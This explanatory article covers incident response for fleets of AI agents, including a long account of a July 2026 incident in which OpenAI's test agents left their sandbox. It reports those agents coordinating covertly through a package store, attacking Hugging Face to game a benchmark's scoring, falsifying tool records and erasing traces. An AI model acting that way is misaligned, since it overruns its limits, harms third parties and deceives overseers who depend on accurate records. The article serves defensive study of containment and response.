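# Incident response for fleets of AI agents and their descendants

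## What are agent fleets and lineages, and what does incident response do?

An AI agent is a software system in which a generative AI model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or making payments. After each action, it checks the result and picks the next step. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent. A fleet is all the instances that one operator runs or is responsible for, and a large fleet can hold thousands, many of them started by other agents.

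Incident response means detecting a problem in a computer system, limiting the damage and restoring the system to a sound state. Security teams developed it for servers, laptops and networks. In a fleet of AI agents, responders also look for related agents, because agents copy one another, start one another and read one another's notes, so a fault in one may have spread to many. An agent's lineage is the recorded chain of its ancestors and descendants.

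### What an agent instance consists of

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published joint guidance on agent incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance defines an agent as typically having at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts or hands a task to, and software that coordinates them. Responders need a finer division than this, because each part fails and spreads in its own way.

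| Part | What it does | Which other instances usually have the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Numbers that training produced and that determine the model's output | Every instance on that model version, often including other companies' agents |
| Surrounding software | Calls the model in a loop, passes its output to tools, starts sub-agents | Every instance of the same release |
| Prompts | Standing instructions about role and limits, plus the task at hand | Standing instructions: all agents in that role. The task: one instance |
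| Memory | Notes, past conversations and documents for later use | Sometimes none, sometimes the whole fleet through a common database |
| Tools | Connections to email, databases, payment systems and the like | Most agents in the same role |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens that make other systems accept the agent's requests | Ideally none, though operators often give a whole group the same key |

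A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 agents that process claims. All of them may send their requests to the same model on a provider's servers. They run the same software release and start from the same standing instructions. The only things specific to each instance are its current task, perhaps some private notes and, if the operator was careful, a key. A defect in a shared part therefore affects all 1,000 agents. Each instance is also spread across several systems, since its software may run on a rented server while its weights are with the model provider, its memory is in a separate database and its tools are run by third parties.

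Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, lists six categories of credentials that AI systems create, from ordinary service accounts to the trust that one agent extends to another. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reports that these credentials are missing from the inventories that incident teams work from. When one is compromised, the team cannot tell what it gave access to, how it is normally used or how to revoke it. Saul's account is based on casework and gives no figures.

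### How descendants arise

A descendant is any agent that derives from an earlier one, and there are five ways for that to happen.

The simplest is an update. The operator replaces one part, such as the prompt or the model version, and the new version keeps the old name, memory and credentials. Some agents write their own updates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what may need to be restored to return such an agent to its previous version: the configuration, memory format, tool versions, switches that turn functions on and off, and request routing. An update that looks like one change can affect several parts, each with its own version history.

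In a fork, someone starts a new agent from another agent's state or code, and the two then change separately. If the insurer copies its claims agent in March to make a fraud-detection agent, the new agent inherits a fault that entered the claims agent in February, but not one that entered in April. If someone recorded the date of the fork, responders can use it to work out whether a fault was copied.

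Spawning is when an agent starts a sub-agent. The sub-agent may run on a different model with different software. It gets instructions from its parent and, usually, some of the parent's authority. It may exist for only a few seconds and start sub-agents of its own in that time.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. It produces either a new set of weights or an adapter, a small add-on that modifies the original. Engineers also merge models by combining their weights, which gives the result two or more parents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists adapters, merged models, direct edits to a model and harmful text in a cache among the things a responder may have to remove or revert.

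The fifth way, inherited memory, doesn't require agents to share a model or code. Suppose a claims agent writes in the shared database that a certain garage's invoices need no second check. A week later, the fraud agent reads the note and acts on it, repeating the claims agent's mistake even though its own software is sound.

So a lineage is more like a web than a family tree. One agent may be a copy of an ancestor, have a parent that started it, and have read the notes of a dozen other agents. Faults travel along some of these links and not others. A stolen key can pass from parent to sub-agent. A bad training example passes into every model fine-tuned from the affected weights, but a sub-agent running on an unrelated model does not pick it up that way. A false note spreads through memory, and it also gets into weights if someone later trains a model on the agents' records. The affected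 set, meaning every agent and stored artifact that a fault could have reached, therefore depends on the kind of fault as well as the lineage.

### Three kinds of trigger

An operator may have to act because of a faulty update, a compromise by an attacker or a control incident.

A faulty update is the operator's or a supplier's own mistake. Nobody intends harm, and yesterday's version usually works.

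A compromise is an incident caused by an attacker. Examples in Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), include malicious inputs, poisoned data, model theft, and tampering with the supply chain of models, hardware and software. The attacker may have got in long before anyone noticed, so the latest backup may not be clean.

In a control incident, agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA add that the actions must compromise policies, controls or security measures, written or unwritten, that the operator uses to set the task's scope or maintain human oversight. A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside. If there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but none occurred, the agencies call it a near-miss.

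The word "uninstructed" is important here, and the agencies explain it in a footnote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary gave the instructions. They therefore do not treat prompt injections or backdoors as the primary cause of a control incident, and both belong under compromise instead.

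A second footnote distinguishes control incidents, which the AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. But a control incident may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies mention unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical equipment.

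In the press release for the same guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A prompt injection would seem to fit that description, and an uninstructed action that never left a test environment might not. The wording in the guidance itself is more useful to a responder, because faulty updates, compromises and control incidents need different remedies. After a faulty update, the operator can often perform a rollback, a return to an earlier state believed to be sound. After a compromise, the operator must also close the way in and carry out revocation, the withdrawal of credentials so that other systems refuse them. A control incident may leave no sound earlier state to return to, because the earlier agents had the same weights and probably the same tendencies, but had not yet met the circumstances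 that brought them out.

Responders often won't know at first which of the three they have. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that bad behaviour can come from an interaction between training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's context, so an investigation may narrow down the factors without tracing the behaviour to a single defect. Microsoft advises containing before investigating, and having at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

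### The response cycle

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had left test environments and got into real organisations' systems. These cases included the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Johnson also notes that the US government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI. The guidance therefore uses "SI agents" and "SI control incidents" where most other writers would use "AI". Its definition of an SI agent does not require superhuman ability.

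The cycle itself is older. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide SP 800-61r3, replaced a 2012 model that had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare in 2012, and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Now, Nelson and colleagues write, incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. Their model has six functions. Govern, identify and protect go on all the time, while detect, respond and recover deal with the incident. The October guidance combines govern, identify and protect into a single preparation stage. It also gives reporting its own stage, whereas Nelson and colleagues spread it across detection, response and recovery.

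| Stage | The ten voluntary practices, in brief |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence. 6. Limit and stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and tighten containment before agents start again |
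| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Inform the government. 10. Inform the public |

Several of the preparations apply directly to fleets. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to let agents communicate only through intended channels, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and map the ways an agent could persist or copy model weights. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should also build the means to block, contain or terminate agents in advance, and run drills.

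In the response stage, acting quickly can conflict with preserving evidence, because an abrupt shutdown can destroy the record of what an agent was doing. The usual compromise is quarantine, in which the responder keeps the agent from acting or communicating but preserves its state for study. For this reason, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* puts quarantine and the capture of lineage ahead of any deletion. Some evidence has to be recorded before an incident. Saul reports that customers often lack logs of prompts, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions, and nobody can collect these afterward.

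Recovery is partly a management decision. According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects once they know the risks. On reporting, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal notice to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

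The agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to deployers, the organisations that put such agents to work. In its release, NSA urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. The hypothetical insurer is a deployer, so it would be using advice written mainly for laboratories, and how it and its model supplier should divide the work is unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work, along with an update of SP 800-61.

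### Why isolating one machine does not settle the incident

When a laptop picks up a virus, the usual first step is to disconnect it from the network. This works fairly well because the virus and most of its access are on the laptop. Suppose the insurer does the same with the server running one misbehaving claims agent.

The server held only the agent's surrounding software. The agent's keys still work for anything that has a copy of them, including sub-agents on other servers. If the fault came with an update, the other 999 instances have it too, and the software that manages the deployment may automatically replace the missing instance with another from the same faulty release.

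Cutting off an agent does not undo what it did earlier. Its notes in the shared database continue to influence the agents that read them, and its emails and payments have already gone out. Because some side effects cannot be rolled back, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends that operators identify these effects before switching an update on and control them more strictly.

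Isolation can also cause harm. Saul describes customers who improvised their response. Stopping an agent corrupted the data of systems that depended on it, rolling back a model broke other services, and isolating a database that agents searched took down production. In these cases, containment did more damage than the attack. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component in advance, with the business cost of each option and the person who has authority to accept it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agentic systems, likewise recommends that operators specify recovery at deployment rather than improvise it afterwards.

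Researchers disagree about where containment should act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it must cover the whole network around an agent, because agents acquire the connections of the systems they work in. The paper mentions firewalls for agents' traffic and monitors that resemble antivirus software, but says none of these is mature enough to use with confidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which addresses more extreme emergencies, aims containment at the infrastructure that AI systems need to run. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's own execution loop. This puts the response close to the fault, but it relies partly on the agent's reasoning, which is in doubt after a compromise or a control incident. Repairing one agent also does not by itself repair related agents.

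Responders also can't easily tell when they have finished. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* measures how complete a rollback is across the descendants that responders have discovered, because the original object may no longer be the only source of the problem. The insurer could repair all 1,000 claims agents and still have February's fault in the fraud agent that somebody forked in March.

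## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about stopping many agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to, so this was a control incident. It is the best documented incident involving many agents, because both companies and several outside researchers published accounts of it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by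 any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in the package store and began leaving each other messages there.

### From the first signs to the August reports

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training runs, agents try to get blocked files through the package store and start leaving notes there for one another |
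| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time an internal team notices the messages and some disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks the store out. Responders discover the compromise and rebuild the store |
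| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
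| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and makes the incident public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the activity, and its relatives |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

### What the outside investigators found, and on whose terms

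The outside team was two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

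Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board took part. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They mostly hoped to learn how the benchmark scored them so they could trick it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They started with about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked samples by hand. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. To test coverage, they picked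 100 messages at random and searched for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The evidence has some unusual weaknesses. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified tool records to show a different command from the one they had run. Every case the team found was a small test, but they might have missed subtler ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assisted the team, had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that the team did not catch for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the team could not rule out that it lied. The message counts are more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did, because the counts come from a direct copy of the board.

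OpenAI also set the terms. It chose the period, formally 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted how narrow this window was. The agreed questions left out the training that preceded the incident, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than a hundred in the private one. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked it. They also acknowledge that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

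There is independent evidence about what the agents did over one week, but OpenAI is almost the only source on how it responded. A later investigation, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation because it used only evidence that the agents had left in public. It describes behaviour missing from earlier accounts, and reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work.

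### Why the earlier signs did not lead to a stop

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the intrusion. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found its agents using the package store to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

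On 5 July, after the outage, OpenAI's responders took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software. The evaluations then resumed, two days after responders opened the incident.

The attack had come from OpenAI's own workload. Repairing the server would have been a reasonable response to an outside attacker, because closing a flaw sets such an attacker back. But after the repair, OpenAI gave the same benchmark to more agents, many of them running the same research model, and they found another flaw.

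OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It adds that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so people can easily mistake hostile-looking traffic from a run for the test working as intended.

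Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security advisers went further and pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. The events of 27 June support the advisers. The monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders found the right cause, but the run continued. Two weeks later, agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

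### What outlasted the individual runs

An agent's run ends when it finishes its task, uses up its budget or someone stops it. In this incident, the end of a run often made little difference, because the agent had already put what it knew in the package store. About ten hours after the main board appeared, the agent that had started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Stopping the first agent at that point would have achieved very little, because the newcomer went on to direct work by hundreds of others.

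OpenAI had already tried a clean start on 6 July, when it brought a rebuilt store online with none of the old messages. The first runs in the investigators' data began at around 21:00 on 7 July, and 19 hours later agents were again leaving messages for one another.

Wiping the store deleted the messages, but the model's weights may have kept the tendency to write them. OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier message board existed. Its later review of that training found that agents had sometimes communicated through improvised channels and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of communicating this way more obvious to agents during testing. The evidence is not conclusive, since an agent in a shared system with an impossible task might have thought of it anyway.

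On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting every rogue account would still have left responders exposed, because agents could use the stolen key to create new ones. Responders needed to replace the key and search the store as well as end the runs.

### How long the shutdown took

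The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's computing cluster. Early on 20 July, responders ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. That day they also blocked the benchmark from running.

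Stopping the model took longer than stopping the benchmark. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The first report of a complete shutdown was wrong even though OpenAI owned all these systems, had outside specialists helping and was giving the incident its full attention.

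The incident also included an accidental test of a mass stop. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply afterwards. Losing the coordinators may not be the only reason, because the attack was also failing to achieve the agents' goals. The remaining agents continued and downloaded Hugging Face's private source code almost a day later. The attack ended only when Hugging Face cut off their access.

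### How each company worked out what the agents had touched

Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company then had to interpret a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. With the model's help, it took hours instead of days to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on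 27 July.

OpenAI held its agents' transcripts but did not know the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its logs contained the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the whole story. The two companies discovered they were investigating the same incident only through a courtesy call, a week after it had ended.

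Each company had records that the other needed. Hugging Face could see which of its systems the agents had entered, but not what they had reasoned, copied or passed to one another. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Hugging Face was asking for the agents' full execution traces and that OpenAI had not agreed. In August, OpenAI reported that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

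Both companies also had to check what the agents might have passed on to others. Hugging Face verified its published software packages and found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets. At OpenAI, agents had placed a tampered software image in the package store, where other workloads could have picked it up. OpenAI found no evidence that any had, but those workloads belonged to the affected set until someone had checked them.

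### What the companies had to rebuild

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines in its clusters. It replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so Hugging Face changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

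The extent of the rebuild is uncertain. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, puts it at roughly a third of Hugging Face's systems, but neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report contains that figure.

OpenAI also had to rebuild. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, then started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, a database and the storage systems. It removed the package store from its research environment. Rebuilding takes more work than deleting known footholds, but a responder can't be confident of having found every change after agents with administrator access have taken thousands of actions.

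### What OpenAI changed in its incident response

The August plan deals mainly with who may stop a run, and when. OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

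OpenAI also promised a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It plans to name the teams that must take part in a response and settle who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. In August it was still developing two more tools. One would find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task type. The other would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not answer.

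OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company tuned its monitoring after learning what to look for. The failure on 27 June was not in detection, so the new decision rules probably matter more than the new monitors.

### Which lessons apply to deployed fleets

Several causes were specific to this test. OpenAI had deliberately turned off protections and asked the agents to break into software. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

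OpenAI tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. In some tests, agents running with the software and instructions from its consumer products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and the outside investigators did not examine them. They suggest that an insurer's claims agents are much less likely to behave this way. But even with a hundredfold reduction, a few agents among tens of thousands may still do so, and a single agent started the main message board. A publicly available model also took part, although without its usual protections.

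The response problems apply more directly to other fleets, because they had little to do with the safeguards. OpenAI had given many agents the same key to the package store, as deployers often do. Revoking a shared key cuts off every agent that uses it, and the logs may not show which agent did what. The insurer's shared database, like the package store, would still hold a stopped agent's notes. An operator with dozens of model versions could overlook one, as OpenAI did. Because agents can falsify their own records, responders need logs that the agents cannot write to.

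Stopping agents was in one respect easier for OpenAI than it would be for a deployer, because OpenAI's agents were running tests and no customer lost a service when the benchmark stopped. If the insurer paused its claims agents for every alert it couldn't explain within 30 minutes, policyholders would wait for their money, and managers would be under pressure to let the agents continue.

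## What do worms, certificate revocations and product recalls teach?

The July 2026 incident is only one case, and OpenAI owned most of the systems involved. People in other fields have spent decades tracking down large numbers of faulty copies, often in places they didn't control. Network engineers fight worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, sometimes have to cancel millions of certificates within days. Manufacturers recall food, drugs and cars. All three groups have published figures on how fast they had to act and how many of the faulty copies they reached.

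### How a delay multiplies the damage

A worm spreads much as an infectious disease does among people with no immunity. The number of new infections depends on how many computers already have the worm and how many vulnerable ones are left. Let i be the fraction of vulnerable computers that have it, and β the number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer contacts per unit of time. Then

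di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

While few computers are infected, 1 − i is close to 1 and the growth is exponential, with a doubling time T = ln 2 / β. If responders wait for a time d before they act, the number of infected computers grows by a factor of

2^(d/T)

Growth slows only when the worm starts to run out of new victims.

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) applied this model to Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. In the paper's simulations, each infected computer tried ten random internet addresses a second, and 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable. At that rate, an infected computer finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, and the total doubles in just under 14 minutes. A one-hour delay multiplies the infections by about 20, and a two-hour delay by more than 400.

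Luck in the first few minutes also affects how far a worm spreads. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average, but it could reach 80% in an unlucky run. Moore and colleagues therefore judged each defence by how it did in bad runs, because a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

Slowing the spread helps a great deal, even without stopping it. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact one it has not contacted before, which could slow a worm's spread by up to a factor of ten. The growth would still be exponential. But if the limit raised the doubling time to 140 minutes, infections would not quite double during a two-hour delay, whereas without the limit they would multiply by 400. Similar limits on how many new agents an agent may message or start would give responders more time.

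The formula applies when affected agents pass the fault on to others. Suppose one of the hypothetical insurer's agents writes a false note, other agents repeat it in their own notes, and the number of affected agents doubles every two hours. If one agent is affected at six in the evening and staff notice at eight the next morning, 128 agents will be affected by then. The formula does not describe an ordinary faulty update, which agents get from a central server at a pace the operator sets.

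The model can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that infected computers find their victims one at a time and at random. A note in a shared database can reach every agent that reads it within minutes. The message board in OpenAI's package store worked this way.

### How quickly and how widely filters had to act

Moore and colleagues compared two ways to contain Code Red. A blacklist blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, so someone has to add each newly infected computer to the list. A content filter blocks any traffic that matches the worm's signature, so one signature stops every copy, including those on computers not yet known to be infected.

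In the study, a defence counted as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours. Even with every computer on the internet taking part, the blacklist had to react to each infection within 20 minutes, about the time an infected computer needed to find its next victim. A slower blacklist never caught up. The content filter could take up to two hours to react.

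Faster worms left less time to respond. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, the blacklist had to react within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and the content filter within 18 minutes. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, even the content filter had only 2 minutes. People can't respond that fast by hand, and Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and response both had to be automatic.

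Coverage mattered as much as speed. With a two-hour reaction time, content filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks let Code Red reach more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers, which carry other networks' traffic, kept it below 5%. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

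These are simulations of one type of worm, and the exact minutes don't carry over to agents, but the difference between the two defences probably does. Stopping misbehaving agents one by one is like blacklisting, and it fails if agents affect others faster than responders can find them. Blocking what spreads, such as a poisoned package or a false note, is like content filtering.

But content filters work poorly when the content changes as it spreads, and this problem is worse with agents. Moore and colleagues point out that some worms change their own code with each copy. If every copy needs its own signature, the filter does no better than a blacklist. Language models routinely reword things, so a false note may exist in fifty versions after fifty agents have summarised it. A filter that looks for the original wording would miss most of them. Responders would need a record of which note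 each summary came from.

Operators have one advantage over internet providers in that they can route all of their own agents' traffic through a few points they control. Containing Code Red would have taken cooperation among dozens of separate providers. The 0.3% result suggests that operators should look hard for anything that bypasses these control points, such as an old test server or a tool with its own internet connection.

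### Conficker: contained but not removed

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Infected computers checked a daily list of 250 internet domains for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and an informal alliance of companies, academics and domain registries began to register or block the domains before Conficker's unknown author could use them.

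Conficker's author responded with a new version that, from April 2009, generated 50,000 domains a day under more than 100 top-level domains, many of them run by individual countries. The alliance had less than three weeks to organise. It blocked most of the domains, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers without using any domain.

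The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the alliance. Nearly all said they had kept the worm's author from taking control of the infected machines, but they were assessing their own work, and the review notes that the author does not seem to have tried very hard. The members called cleanup their biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the early versions.

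That range shows that after a year of work by some of the best specialists in the field, nobody knew the number of infected computers to within a factor of two. The alliance could count the internet addresses from which infected computers contacted its servers, about 6 million, but several computers can share one address and one computer can use several.

Some computers caught the Conficker worm again after cleaning because it also spread through USB drives. People saved their files to a drive, cleaned the computer, then plugged the drive back in and reinfected the computer. A rebuilt agent could pick up a false note again from a shared database in the same way. Conficker also deleted the restore points that Windows uses to return to an earlier state, which is a reason to store agents' backups where the agents can't change them.

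The comparison is weaker when an operator holds every copy of its agents, because it can repair them without asking anyone. The alliance fighting Conficker was trying to help strangers. Many didn't know they were infected, and some ran pirated copies of Windows and avoided official updates. Once customers or other companies hold copies of the agents, the operator's position is closer to the alliance's.

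### Emotet: removing malware from other people's computers

Emotet was malware that criminals used to install other malware, such as ransomware. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign police replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdiction with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut each computer off from the criminals.

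German police had built a removal date into the file, and on 25 April 2021 it triggered an uninstall routine for Emotet on roughly a million computers. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) describes the removal as partial. The routine stopped Emotet's services and deleted the registry entry that started it, but left other files in place, along with anything else that criminals had installed through Emotet, including any ransomware.

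The published counts differ because they measure different things. The Department of Justice reports that 1.6 million computers appeared to be infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. The figure of about a million, which SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* also gives, is for computers that were to receive the removal command. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites a German police count of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers for evidence. None of these figures is for computers that someone later checked and found clean.

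The Emotet case is a reason to give a fleet an update channel that reaches every instance and still works when the agents can't be trusted. The police could reach so many computers only because the criminals had built such a channel. The channel is also dangerous, because whoever controls it controls every machine on it.

The operation also raised a legal question, because the police had changed software on computers without the owners' consent and mostly without their knowledge. Bertram's lecture slides for the Frankfurt prosecutors' cybercrime office describe a "hybrid" court order that combined seizing evidence with technical measures and also covered systems investigators had not yet discovered. Netzpolitik's *Emotet-Takedown* called the takedown a great success but argued that Germany's federal police had probably exceeded their powers and that the measures needed legal review.

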